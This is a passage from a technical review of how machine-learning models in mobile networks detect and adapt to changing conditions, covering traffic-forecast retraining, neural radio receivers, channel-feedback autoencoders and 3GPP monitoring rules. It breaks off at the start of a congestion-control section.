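Detection uses the model's daily error, averaged over all base stations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares recent errors with earlier ones by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of earlier errors were below 0.1 but only 40% of recent ones are, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. A gap too large to attribute to chance counts as drift. The test flagged the beginning and end of the quarantine period, and anomalies in 2019 and 2021. Without a list of all the true breaks, Liu and colleagues could only check the alarms against known events, so the rates of missed breaks and false alarms are unknown.

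To explain an alarm, LEAF shuffles the values of each input separately and measures how much the forecasts worsen. It groups correlated inputs, keeps the most important one from each group, divides that input's range into bins and computes the error in each bin. For an alarm in early 2022, the most important input was the past volume of downloaded data. Between 0.6 and 1.3 million Mb, the error was more than ten times that on the training data. The training data had no examples above 1.5 million Mb, so the model was extrapolating there, like the straight line at 95% load in the first section.

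For retraining, LEAF drops some old examples and draws extra ones from the bins with high error, keeping the training set the same size. A bin's extra weight is proportional to its error for steady KPIs and to the cube of its error for erratic ones. Under the cubic rule, a bin with three times the error of another gets 27 times the extra weight.

### Periodic or triggered retraining

The usual practice is to retrain at fixed intervals on the latest data. The alternative is to retrain only when a detector raises an alarm, with or without using LEAF to choose the training examples. The table shows how much each scheme changed a decision-tree model's average error compared with never retraining, for the 412 fixed base stations. The number of retrainings is in brackets.

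| KPI | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | On alarm, latest data | On alarm, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | −30% (39) | −20% (13) | −32% (27) | −33% (28) |
| Peak active users | −45% (39) | −16% (13) | −35% (25) | −47% (35) |
| Throughput | −20% (39) | −17% (13) | −24% (28) | −24% (31) |
| Connections established | −35% (39) | −26% (13) | −38% (25) | −38% (31) |
| Dropped calls | +2% (39) | −5% (13) | −4% (17) | −4% (9) |
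| Gaps in voice calls | +3% (39) | −4% (13) | +45% (17) | −6% (19) |

Most of the benefit for the steadier KPIs comes from retraining at the right time. LEAF's choice of training examples adds about one percentage point or less for data volume, throughput and connections, but it matters more for gaps in voice calls, where retraining on the latest data after each alarm made the model much worse. Part of the gain for peak users comes from recovering faster from the lost records.

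Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that LEAF consistently outperforms periodic and triggered retraining. Across four types of model, the basic form of LEAF had the lowest error in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and KPI, and in none that used the nearest-neighbour method. They also compared LEAF with periodic retraining only at intervals of 30 or 90 days. In a separate experiment on the growing network, weekly retraining reduced the error for data volume by 40%, while the best version of LEAF reduced it by 33%. Weekly retraining also did better for peak users and throughput, but increased the error for dropped calls by 48%.

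Weekly retraining required 169 retrainings, compared with 30 for that version of LEAF. Two weeks of daily records from 898 base stations make at most 12,572 rows, which a decision-tree model can learn quickly. The reduction therefore matters more if staff have to check every new model before it goes into use.

Results for the erratic KPIs are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report that, for gaps in voice calls on the growing network, retraining every 90 days increased the error by 42% in one experiment and reduced it by 3% in another.

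### When to discard old data

The pandemic also provided a test in Milan. Pimpinella, Di Giusto and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Busy-Hour Downlink Traffic in Cellular Networks*, used hourly data from about 1,500 Vodafone base stations for January to July 2020. They trained three methods on data up to 31 May to forecast the city's total traffic in each day's busiest hour, and tested them on June and July.

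Training on more history generally made the forecasts worse. For forecasts one month ahead, a neural network had an average error of 4.9% when trained on May alone and 7.3% when trained on April and May. A classical statistical model that extrapolates weekly patterns had an error of 3.9% in both cases. Pimpinella and colleagues advise operators to update their models often and discard older data when demand changes suddenly. All the methods underestimated the highest peak, which operators have to build for, by at least 7.4% one month ahead and 11.9% two months ahead.

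The test began as the lockdown ended, so it shows how well models recover from a sudden change, not how they cope when one begins. In the US data, Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained on a more recent period was not necessarily better, because conditions after a sudden change could resemble an earlier period. Old data are therefore worth keeping if demand may return to its former pattern.

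### How newer forecasters adapt

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction*, keep updating a neural network while it is in use. Their detector compares the model's current loss with its recent losses:

z = (μ − μ̄) / (σ / √B)

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the current loss, and μ̄ is the mean of the last B = 100 losses. While z is small, the model makes one small adjustment for each new batch of data. When z indicates drift, it trains for several rounds on a mixture of recent and older data.

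The method was tested on four real datasets with natural changes. The best known covers Milan in November and December 2013, when average traffic was 435 units on weekdays and 269 on holidays. Compared with a fixed model, the full method reduced the mean squared error by 9% in Milan and by 1.5% to 12% on the other three datasets. Removing the response to drift raised the error by only 1.4% to 3.2%. On the Milan and Taiwanese datasets, most of the benefit came from the method's small, continual adjustments.

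Tziouvaras and colleagues' two detectors don't need ground-truth labels for new data. The first has the deployed model label the new data and keeps the labels given with at least 90% confidence. It then trains a small classifier on the original data, followed by the newly labeled data, and signals that retraining is needed if the classifier's training scores differ greatly between the two stages. The second learns the structure of the new data without labels and checks how well what it learned transfers to the original task.

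Tziouvaras and colleagues tested the two detectors on locating devices and recognising faulty radio links, not on forecasting traffic. The measurements were real, but the researchers created the drift by mixing in positions or faults absent from the training data. In the location test, the detectors caught eight and nine of ten drifted batches, with no false alarms in 20 normal ones. The best classical method caught seven and raised three false alarms. A forecaster could use such a detector before the true traffic is known, but a detector that checks only the inputs would miss a concept shift that leaves them unchanged. The first detector also relies on the model's confidence, which can be high even for inputs far from the training data.

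*TUBO* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic between every pair of sites in three wired networks, and operators can use the forecasts to choose routes. The tests used real bursts, meaning traffic far above the recent average. One model predicts whether a burst is coming, and if so, the operator relies on the latest measurement. Otherwise, four forecasting models each make repeated predictions with random parts of the model switched off, and TUBO uses the one whose predictions vary least after calibration.

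This reduced the average error from 5.6 to 1.4 Mbps compared with existing deep learning methods. The burst model caught 86% to 94% of bursts, but most of its warnings were false. In one network, 3.4% of values were bursts. The model caught 92.5% of them and 93.9% of all its predictions were correct, so out of every 1,000 values it flagged about 31 real bursts and 59 ordinary values. A model that never predicted a burst would have been correct 96.6% of the time, but would have caught no bursts. Yuan and colleagues treat lasting shifts as a separate problem, to be solved by retraining. They expect the uncertainty estimate to rise on unfamiliar traffic, but did not test this on a lasting shift.

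Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, leave the model alone and correct its output. After each forecast, they compute a correction from the errors so far:

correction = Kp × latest error + Ki × sum of past errors + Kd × change in error

The study simulated drift by adding surges and moving hotspots to the 2013 Milan data, which it describes as 5G data although 5G did not exist then. Two models, HiSTM and HiSTM-Nested, forecast traffic ten minutes ahead. For a hotspot that grew slowly, the correction reduced the average error across 16 cells by 13% for HiSTM and 30% for HiSTM-Nested. In the other four scenarios, it reduced the error by 6% to 9% for HiSTM and 17% to 26% for HiSTM-Nested.

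The correction acts slowly. The typical Ki was about 0.00017 for HiSTM and 0.0016 for HiSTM-Nested. A constant error shrinks by roughly that fraction at each ten-minute step, so halving it takes about four weeks with HiSTM and three days with HiSTM-Nested. The other two terms have little effect on this speed. Larger gains would speed up the correction but also make the forecasts follow random fluctuations.

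### The cost of learning the error late

An operator can detect a lockdown on its first day, because traffic differs greatly from the forecast made 180 days earlier. Correcting the forecasts takes much longer. By 15 March 2020, the operator had already made its 180-day forecasts for every day up to 11 September, using only data from before the break. The overestimates lasted 231 days, so retraining could not have improved the 180-day forecasts for the first 180 of them. After that, a model trained on lockdown traffic might have kept predicting similar traffic for the following winter.

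Yet LEAF's errors fall soon after an alarm. Liu and colleagues appear to score each new model on the days just after its retraining, although a forecast made 180 days ahead for those days could only have come from an older model. If so, the gains in the table are for forecasts revised at short notice, which are useful for adjusting a network but too late for building one. This scoring probably inflates the gains from weekly retraining most, because that schedule supplies the newest models.

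The method of Fu and colleagues has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its Milan forecasts reach ten hours ahead, so their full loss is known only ten hours later. The published algorithm updates the model with each batch's loss and continues to the next batch without waiting. If that batch starts less than ten hours later, the model learns from traffic that an operator could not yet have measured.

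Data on the causes of demand could give earlier warning of sudden changes. Vesselinova and Ilmonen added vehicle counts and speeds to a forecaster for cells along a California highway and reduced its errors by about 60%. However, they had simulated the phone traffic from the same road data, so the improvement is partly due to the experiment's design.

None of these tests included an attacker, so they are evidence only about natural and simulated changes. An attacker could exploit retraining by poisoning the data, and LEAF might make this easier because it gives extra weight to the kinds of readings that the model predicts worst.

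## Neural radio receivers and channel feedback in unfamiliar surroundings

Every radio transmission contains pilots, which are symbols whose values the receiver already has. Pilots provide evidence of the receiver's errors many times a second, whereas a traffic forecast can be checked only when the forecast period arrives. Most safeguards for neural receivers rely on pilots.

When a phone sends data to a base station, it turns each group of bits into a symbol, a complex number that sets the strength and phase of a radio wave. With 16 possible symbols (16-QAM), each one carries four bits. A 5G phone can send many symbols side by side on narrow neighbouring frequencies, or subcarriers, a scheme called OFDM (orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing). A short stretch of transmission therefore forms a grid, for example 72 subcarriers wide and 14 time steps long. In each cell of the grid the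 base station receives

y = h·s + w

where s is the symbol sent, h is the complex number by which the radio channel scales and rotates it, and w is noise. The receiver has y and needs s, but h is unknown. A conventional receiver works in three steps:

1. Channel estimation. In the pilot cells s is known, so the receiver divides y by s to estimate h. This is the least-squares (LS) estimate. The receiver fills in the other cells from the nearest pilots.
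2. Equalisation. Dividing y by h would recover s, but where the channel is weak it would also magnify the noise. The linear minimum mean square error (LMMSE) method instead multiplies y by h*/(|h|² + σ²), where h* is the complex conjugate of h, σ² is the noise power and the symbols have an average power of 1. With h = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, plain division multiplies the noise by 10 and LMMSE multiplies it by 5.
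3. Demapping. For each bit, the receiver works out how likely it is to be 0 or 1. These "soft bits" go to a decoder, which corrects errors.

The receiver's weak point is estimating the channel between pilots. The channel changes quickly over time if the phone moves fast, and across frequencies if some echoes arrive late. An echo that arrives τ seconds after the main signal makes the channel's strength ripple across frequency with a period of 1/τ. Across a band of 5.76 MHz, an echo 50 nanoseconds (ns) late makes less than a third of a ripple, and one 1,000 ns late makes almost six. The delay spread measures how widely the arrival times are scattered.

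A neural receiver replaces all three steps with one network. DeepRx, a widely used design from Nokia Bell Labs, takes the whole grid, the pilots and a rough channel estimate as input and outputs soft bits. It can use patterns in the data cells as well as in the pilots. On channels like those in its training data, it makes fewer bit errors than the LS and LMMSE chain.

### When the conventional receiver wins

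A neural receiver that outperforms a conventional one on some channels can do worse on others. Obeed and Jian (2025), in *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, trained a neural receiver on one standard simulated channel with a delay spread of 100 ns. It worked well there, but it did worse than the conventional receiver on another standard channel with a delay spread of 1,000 ns.

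Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury (2025) studied such reversals more systematically in *VERITAS*. They trained DeepRx six times on narrow sets of simulated conditions and compared it with an LS and LMMSE receiver under other conditions.

| Training conditions | Test conditions | Did DeepRx fall below the conventional receiver? |
|---|---|---|
| No direct path, only echoes | With and without a direct path | No |
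| Direct path | No direct path | Yes, above about 12 dB |
| Phone moving at 18–20 m/s | 1, 16 and 17 m/s | No |
| Phone moving at 0–2 m/s | 3, 4 and 20 m/s | Yes, from 4 m/s |
| Delay spread 400–500 ns | 10–80 ns | No |
| Delay spread 10–80 ns | 100, 200 and 400 ns | Yes, at 400 ns above about 6 dB |

The decibel values are ratios of signal energy per bit to noise. Receivers trained on difficult channels coped with easy ones, but not the other way round. This is probably because a network trained on slowly changing channels learns to average over large parts of the grid, which suppresses noise on those channels but blurs a channel that changes quickly. An operator who can't cover every condition in training should therefore favour the difficult ones.

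The reversal also depends on noise. When the signal is weak, noise causes most of the errors, and the neural receiver may still perform better. Its mismatch with the channel matters more when the signal is strong. On one of their channels, Obeed and Jian found that the neural receiver was better at low signal-to-noise ratios and worse at high ones.

Soltani and colleagues state gaps only near the crossing points, where the gaps are small. DeepRx got 2.6 more bits per thousand wrong at 14 dB without a direct path, 14 more at 6 dB and 20 m/s, and 10 more at 10 dB and 400 ns. These errors are counted before decoding, which would correct many of them.

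### A learned choice between two receivers

Obeed and Jian's remedy keeps both receivers and adds a small neural network, the decider, that picks one for each grid. To train it, they ran both receivers on simulated signals and labelled each set of received pilots 1 if the neural receiver made fewer errors and 0 otherwise. The trained decider takes the pilots as input and outputs a number u between 0 and 1. The neural receiver processes the grid if u is at least 0.5, and the conventional one does otherwise. The decider has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the neural receiver, and only one of the two receivers has to run for each grid.

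Because of these labels, the decider predicts which receiver will do better, whereas the novelty detector for video players detected only unfamiliar inputs. Half of the changes in conditions that Soltani and colleagues tested did not hurt DeepRx relative to the conventional receiver, so a pure novelty detector would have given up DeepRx's advantage unnecessarily in those cases.

Obeed and Jian simulated 18 channels and trained the neural receiver on three of them in one set-up and seven in another. The decider, which chooses between the neural receiver and a conventional one, also had training data from one extreme channel on which they expected the neural receiver to fail. When the neural receiver failed on a channel absent from training, the decider chose the conventional one. On the channel where the better receiver depended on the noise, it switched between them and sometimes beat both.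 When each grid came from a randomly chosen channel, the combination matched or beat the better receiver.

Obeed and Jian describe the decider's choices as highly accurate but do not report its rates of missed and false alarms. All 18 channels came from the same simulation software, and the random test included the channels used for training. The decider is itself a neural network and could receive pilots unlike any in its training data. Even a perfect decider can only match the better of its two receivers, and both may perform poorly on a fast-changing channel.

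### VERITAS: detect a change, compare, then retrain

Soltani and colleagues' system aims to restore the neural receiver by retraining it, but only when needed. Retraining takes computing power and requires the phone to send signals with known bits in place of data. The system has a detector called the Monitor, a conventional receiver that is normally off, and a Performance Comparator.

The Monitor is a neural network that reads the pilots of three consecutive 5G frames, 30 milliseconds in all, and turns them into a list of 256 numbers. Its training uses triples of examples, with two (a and p) from the same channel condition and one (n) from another:

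loss = max(‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1, 0)

This pulls examples of the same condition together and pushes different conditions apart, so each familiar condition forms a cluster. Soltani and colleagues then give each cluster a centre and a radius that encloses 95% of its training examples.

For a new input, the Monitor finds the K nearest training examples. It accepts the input as familiar if the input lies within the cluster's radius and is no farther from the cluster's centre than at least one of those examples. A larger K therefore makes acceptance more likely, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

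The Monitor detected more than 97% of inputs with a lost direct path and more than 98% of those with new speeds at every K tested. False alarms fell from 9–12% at K = 5 to 3–5% at K = 15. Changes in delay spread were much harder to detect. At K = 5, the Monitor caught 61% of inputs with a delay spread of 200 ns and 78% of those with 400 ns, with about 20% false alarms. At K = 15, it caught 38% and 60%, with 4–6% false alarms.

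The paper's abstract gives 78% accuracy for delay spread, but that figure is for 400 ns alone. Its conclusion gives 69%, roughly the mean of the two conditions. The paper also reports that detection at 400 ns and K = 5 ranged from 19% to 44% across noise levels. These values can't average 78%, so the delay-spread figures deserve some caution.

The difficulty is partly physical, because the received pilots hardly differ between an echo that arrives 80 ns late and one that arrives 200 ns late. The 72 subcarriers probably span about 1.1 MHz. Across that band, the first echo produces about a tenth of a ripple cycle in the channel's frequency response, and the second produces about a fifth.

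If the Monitor checks a new 30-millisecond window as soon as the last one ends, a 5% false alarm rate produces one or two false alarms a second on a familiar channel. The Comparator is needed because retraining after each one would be impractical. A miss is less serious than it would be with a single check, because another window follows at once, but the Monitor may miss the same channel repeatedly.

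After an alarm, the conventional receiver runs alongside DeepRx on the same signals. The Comparator, which has no access to the true bits, converts each receiver's soft bits into probabilities, counts those between 0.1 and 0.9, and judges the receiver with more of these uncertain bits to be worse. In a test at 20 m/s, DeepRx had 680,000 uncertain bits out of 4.5 million, compared with 6,000 for the conventional receiver, and it also had the higher error rate.

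Using a single frame of 36,000 bits, the Comparator was right in 86% of cases when the channel type varied, 93% when speed varied and 95% when delay spread varied. These averages include familiar channels, where it was nearly always right. It was right in 77% or 78% of cases without a direct path and in 75% at 20 m/s. At 20 m/s and 6 dB it was wrong every time. Soltani and colleagues point out that most mistakes occur where the two receivers perform about equally, so a wrong decision has little effect on performance.

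A more serious risk is that the Comparator uses uncertainty as a sign of error. DeepRx did become uncertain on these simulated channels, but the ReLU theorem in the first section shows that classifiers can also be confidently wrong far from their training data. If DeepRx were confidently wrong, the Comparator would select it.

The system also saves only a limited amount of computation. Soltani and colleagues estimate that one retraining takes as much computation as running the Monitor for 150 seconds, so the system uses less than periodic retraining only if the receiver would otherwise be retrained more than once every 150 seconds. They tested the Monitor and the Comparator but not a retrained receiver.

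### Learning from pilots while receiving

The receiver in Obeed and Jian (2026), *Learning During Detection*, keeps learning as it works, so there is no need to decide whether to retrain it. Ordinary pilots have fixed places and values, so a network trained on them would learn little about data symbols. Obeed and Jian therefore place the pilots at random and draw their values from the same set as the data. The phone and base station agree on the random pattern beforehand, for example by sharing the seed that generates it.

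The receiver then hides half of the pilots from a copy of the network, which has to work out their bits as if they were data. Since the receiver knows the correct bits, it can train the copy on its errors. After each batch, the receiver transfers the copy's weights to the working network, so reception never stops. A variant that uses fewer computing resources trains a single network, which has to pause during each update and has fewer pilots to work with.

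In simulation, a neural receiver was trained on delay spreads of 40 to 50 ns and then tested at 400 to 410 ns. Without updates, its error rate rose sharply, especially when the signal was strong. Updating it on 24,000 grids from the new channel improved it considerably, and after 50,000 it performed almost as well as it had originally. When the delay spread drifted by 20 ns every 16,000 grids, the updated receiver's error rate stayed below 2 in 1,000, while the fixed receiver's rose to 50 in 1,000.

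Recovery over 50,000 grids takes at least 25 seconds at half a millisecond per grid, a common length in 5G. A car at 50 km/h travels about 350 metres in that time, and the channel may have changed again by then, although the receiver also kept up when the delay spread shifted by 20 ns every 480 grids. The fixed receiver is a weak baseline because its training covered a range of only 10 ns. Soltani and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed receiver trained on long delay spreads would have lost much less.

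The method needs no extra pilots, but phones would have to send pilots in positions that current standards don't allow for. The receiver would request pilots in these positions when it detects a drop in performance, but Obeed and Jian don't say how it would detect one.

### Signs of novelty inside the network

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues look for unfamiliar radio channels in the activations of DeepRx, the numbers its internal layers produce for each input. They summarise one layer's activations by sampling their distribution at ten points for each of the layer's feature channels. A clustering algorithm then groups inputs with similar distributions. An input outside every cluster counts as out-of-distribution, so the edges of the clusters act as the threshold.

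DeepRx was trained on delay spreads between 10 and 300 ns, and the unfamiliar inputs all had a delay spread of 1,000 ns. An earlier version of the method accepted 15.6% of the unfamiliar inputs as familiar, while the new version accepted only two. But the new version also rejected 21% of the familiar inputs, compared with 8.2% before, so some of its improvement may come from stricter boundaries. With a decision every half millisecond, that rate would produce about 420 false alarms a second, so a usable monitor would have to combine many decisions.

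The clustering was disappointing because nearly all the inputs fell into one large group, ordered smoothly by signal-to-noise ratio. Tuononen and colleagues also trained separate models to read the delay spread from DeepRx's activations, but these did little better than guessing the average. With a bandwidth of 5.76 MHz, the receiver can't separate echoes less than about 174 ns apart, which covers much of the range from 10 to 300 ns. A spread of 1,000 ns is far outside that range and easier to detect. The near-perfect score for detecting it is therefore little evidence of how well the method detects smaller changes, such as the 200 ns that VERITAS often missed. Tuononen and colleagues acknowledge that one scenario is too few.

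### Adding a camera

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (Farzanullah, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a foundation model. The model turns an image from a camera on the base station and a measurement of the radio channel into two lists of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the image and measurement come from the same moment. The detector joins the two lists, then averages the joined lists over the training data for each known base station to get one prototype per site.

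For a new input, sₖ is its similarity to the prototype of site k, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is the largest of

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

and an input with a low score counts as unfamiliar. The constant τ, called the temperature, worked best at 10 or more. With four sites and τ = 100, every possible score lies between 0.25 and 0.254, because the similarities differ by at most 2. In this range the score is practically 1/4 plus the gap between the largest similarity and the average one, divided by 4τ. The detector therefore measures how much more an input resembles its nearest site than it resembles the known sites in general.

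The familiar data came from four simulated base stations along a highway, and the unfamiliar data from five at city junctions. The detector had an AUROC of 0.88, meaning it rated a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one 88% of the time (guessing gives 50%). With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, 46% of unfamiliar ones still passed. With the best simpler scores, about 56% passed.

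Most of the detector's performance came from the camera. Pictures alone had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with about 0.67 for channel data alone. Telling a highway from a city junction by sight is easy, and most receivers have no camera. An operator also knows when it installs equipment at a new site, so the detector would be more useful for changes at an existing site, which this experiment did not include. Farzanullah and colleagues also did not measure whether the inputs the detector accepted would have caused errors in the model's later tasks.

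The table gives the detectors' missed alarms (unfamiliar inputs accepted) and false alarms (familiar inputs flagged).

| Detector | Unfamiliar condition | Threshold | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, Obeed and Jian | Simulated channels absent from training | u = 0.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitor, Soltani and colleagues | No direct path | 95% radius, K = 15 | Under 3% | 5% |
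| Same | Speeds of 3, 4 and 20 m/s | 95% radius, K = 15 | Under 2% | 3–4% |
| Same | Delay spread 200 / 400 ns | 95% radius, K = 5 | 39% / 22% | 19–20% |
| Same | Delay spread 200 / 400 ns | 95% radius, K = 15 | 62% / 40% | 4–6% |
| Activations, Tuononen and colleagues | Delay spread 1,000 ns | Edge of clusters | Two inputs | 21% |
| Camera and channel, Farzanullah and colleagues | City instead of highway | Accepts 95% of familiar inputs | 46% | 5% |

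The rows are not a ranking, because the conditions differ so much in difficulty.

### Channel feedback at a new site

To aim a signal at one phone, a base station with many antennas needs up-to-date channel state information (CSI), which describes the channel to that phone. Many networks send and receive on different frequencies, and the channel differs between the two, so the phone has to measure the channel from the base station and report it back. This report is called channel feedback.

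The full description of the channel is too long for the phone to send. With 32 antennas and 32 subcarriers, it has 1,024 complex numbers, or about 12,000 bits at six bits per real number, while typical experiments allow around 200 bits. Standard 5G phones pick entries from a fixed codebook. The learned alternative is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder on the phone compresses the channel into a short code, and a decoder at the base station reconstructs the channel from it.

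An autoencoder learns which channels are common in its training environment and uses its few bits to tell them apart. Buildings and streets determine the directions and delays of the echoes, so the patterns differ at a new site. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback in Unseen Environments*, trained models on simulated data from one city environment and tested them on 90 others. A plain autoencoder's reconstruction error, measured as its power relative to the power of the channel, was 8 dB higher than that of their own method, EG-CsiNet, or about six times as large.

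EG-CsiNet uses physics to make new sites look like familiar ones:

1. It splits the channel into clusters of echoes with similar directions and delays, by a matrix method called singular value decomposition. It keeps as many clusters as it needs to cover 99% of the channel's power.
2. It shifts each cluster so that its peak lies at a standard direction and delay, and turns its phase to a standard value.
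3. The encoder compresses each shifted cluster. The phone sends the codes, plus 15 bits per cluster for the original position and phase.
4. The base station decodes each cluster, moves it back and adds the clusters up.

Sites differ mainly in the number and position of their clusters. After the shift, a single cluster looks much the same at every site, so the neural network receives few unfamiliar inputs. A standard measure of the distance between the channel distributions of different sites fell from 33.8 to 10.4. The approach resembles replacing load with 1/(1 − load) as the input in the first section, which used knowledge of queues to achieve what additional data could not. Shifting alone improved on the plain autoencoder by 6 dB, and splitting the channel into clusters added more than 2.5 dB at higher bit counts.

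Some of the 8 dB gap does not come from the new surroundings. An earlier version of the method, in Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Environment Generalizability for Deep Learning-Based CSI Feedback*, was about 4.5 dB better than its rivals even in the training environment. If the two versions are comparable, the new sites account for only about 3.5 dB of the gap. EG-CsiNet also beat the standard codebook at the unseen sites, and it beat UniversalNet+, a rival that aligns each channel as a whole, by more than 3.5 dB.

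The strongest evidence comes from a test on real measurements from a university campus. Wang and colleagues trained the models on a statistical channel simulator and tested them on these measurements without adjustment. EG-CsiNet's error was 7.5 dB lower than the plain autoencoder's and 3.5 dB lower than UniversalNet+'s. Splitting the channel helped less than in simulation, probably because the simulator leaves out imperfections of real hardware. With fewer than 100 bits, splitting made the results worse, because the method gives every cluster the same number of bits, however weak the cluster is. The full procedure took about 4 ms on a desktop graphics card, but Wang and colleagues have not yet timed it on a phone.

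The other remedy is to retrain with some data from the new site. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, moved channel-feedback models between two simulators, one that traces rays and one that draws channels from statistical rules. The models failed without retraining, but fine-tuning on data from the new simulator restored most of the lost performance. A model moved from simulation to a real network may face a similar shift in conditions.

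### What the standards provide

3GPP, the international body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, publishes them in numbered releases. Its Release 18 study of learned models, Technical Report 38.843, covers three uses: channel feedback, the choice of radio beams, and positioning. Neural receivers are not among them. The study sets out four tests of generalisation, for two datasets A and B from different conditions:

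- Case 1: train on part of A and test on another part of A.
- Case 2: train on A and test on B.
- Case 3: train on A, fine-tune on part of B and test on the rest of B.
- Case 4: train on a mixture of A and part of B, and test on the rest of B.

Gao and colleagues report that most research stops at Case 1. The tests of EG-CsiNet at unseen sites are examples of Case 2. 3GPP prescribes the settings for simulating the data but provides no common dataset, so two companies can both pass Case 2 on different data. The four cases measure only how well a model performs on B, not whether anyone would notice that the model was no longer operating in A.

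3GPP's life cycle management is meant to detect when a model no longer suits its surroundings. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) describes the five functions of this process: data collection, training, model storage, inference (running the model) and management. The management function receives results from performance monitoring, which compares the model's outputs with later measurements, and environment detection, which compares current inputs with the training data. If either indicates a problem, the management function can retrain the model, switch to another or fall back to the conventional method.

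Release 19 turned part of this into binding specifications, and the group responsible for the physical radio layer froze its part in June 2025. The release covers one-sided models, which run entirely on the phone or entirely in the network. It specifies how to use them to predict the best beam, predict the channel a few milliseconds ahead and locate phones, and it defines a general framework for managing them.

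Channel prediction has the most detailed monitoring. Phones usually report the channel every 40 to 160 ms, and a moving phone's channel changes in between, so a model on the phone predicts it 4 or 8 ms ahead. The quality measure compares the predicted antenna weights w̃ with the right ones w:

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

SGCS stands for squared generalised cosine similarity, and the superscript H means the conjugate transpose. It is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Huang and colleagues describe three types of monitoring:

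- Type 1: the phone computes the SGCS itself and sets a one-bit warning flag when the value has stayed below the network's threshold for N checks in a row.
- Type 2: the phone sends both the prediction and the measured channel, and the base station does the comparison. This uses the most radio capacity and serves mainly for debugging.
- Type 3: the phone sends only the SGCS, in about eight bits, and the base station compares it with the threshold.

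After a warning, the network can send the phone an update of a few kilobytes, restore an earlier model or return to ordinary channel reports. The true values are available within milliseconds, so this monitor avoids the long delay involved in checking traffic forecasts. Type 1 can still miss frequent failures. With N = 5, a model that repeatedly fails four checks and then passes one never triggers the flag.

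Release 19 does not include autoencoders for channel feedback. These are two-sided models, whose encoder and decoder must match but may come from different manufacturers. In June 2025, 3GPP approved Release 20 work on them, including the pairing, monitoring and fallback of the two halves. Gao and colleagues' 2026 account still describes two-sided compression as under study, with specifications expected in a later release. So as of that account, the type of model used in EG-CsiNet's experiments had no finished rules for monitoring or fallback.

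### Deliberate interference

None of the five studies of detectors and adaptive receivers tested its method against deliberate interference, and none of the four generalisation cases includes an attacker, but the designs suggest where an attacker would start.

A jammer can save energy by disturbing only the pilots. They fill 108 of the 1,008 cells in Soltani and colleagues' grid, so disturbing them takes about a tenth of the energy needed to disturb every cell equally. The Monitor would probably raise an alarm, and the decider might switch to the conventional receiver. But that receiver estimates the channel entirely from the pilots, while a neural receiver can also use the data cells, so the attack could hurt the fallback more.

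A jammer could also disturb the data but not the pilots. The decider and the Monitor use only the pilots, so neither would detect the attack. The Comparator might detect a surge in uncertain bits, but it runs only after the Monitor raises an alarm. The activation method is more likely to detect the attack, because DeepRx processes the whole grid.

The Monitor's training may also cause it to miss some jamming. It needs at least two conditions to learn from triples, and the direct-path experiment had only one. Soltani and colleagues created a second by replacing the pilots with random noise in the same range of values, and treated it as familiar. The Monitor learned to accept such inputs and raised few alarms on them. If a jammer covered the pilots with similar noise, the Monitor might mistake the result for a known channel.

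Continual learning exposes the receiver to poisoning. An attacker can distort the signals the receiver trains on, but can't falsify the correct answers paired with them, because the phone and base station generate those from a shared secret pattern. Half a minute of interference would supply tens of thousands of training examples. The receiver might learn to cope with the interference and then perform worse when the interference stops.

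The monitoring in Release 19 relies on what phones report. A phone with altered software could send a good score for a failing model, or a bad score to force the network back to ordinary reports. This would mainly harm the phone's own connection. However, base stations that serve several phones at once on the same frequencies use these reports to keep the phones' signals apart, so a false report could also affect other phones.

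## Congestion control: learned rules under hostile network conditions

Congestion control is the part of a sender's software that sets how fast it sends data, as when a server sends a chunk that a video player has requested. The sender can't see the queues along the path, so it learns about them only from the receiver's acknowledgements, which show how long each round trip took and which packets never arrived.

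Suppose a link carries 48 Mbps, or 4,000 packets of 1,500 bytes a second, and a round trip takes 20 ms when no packets are queued. This 20 ms is the path's base delay. The congestion window is the maximum number of unacknowledged packets the sender may have under way. A window of 40 packets uses half the link, and a window of 80 fills it. With a window of 120, the link carries no more than it did at 80, and the extra 40 packets wait in the queue, lengthening the round trip to 30 ms. If the router's buffer has room for 80 packets, any window above 160 causes losses. The 80 packets that just fill the link are the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), and engineers often state buffer sizes as multiples of it.

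Packet loss and increased delay can both occur without congestion. A radio link may lose packets when there is no queue. A sender estimates queueing delay by subtracting the minimum round-trip time (RTT) it has seen from the current RTT. If the route changes and the base delay rises from 20 ms to 60 ms, the sender measures 40 ms of extra delay, the same as a queue of 160 packets would cause. A sender that mistakes the longer route for a queue would shrink its window when it should triple it.

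Cubic, the default in many operating systems, responds to loss. It widens its window quickly at first, slowly near the size at which it last lost packets, and then quickly again. After a loss, it cuts the window by 30%. Cubic therefore tends to fill buffers, and it slows down needlessly on a link that loses packets at random. BBR instead estimates the link's bandwidth and the minimum RTT, and keeps roughly their product in flight.

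### How Aurora and Orca learn the rule

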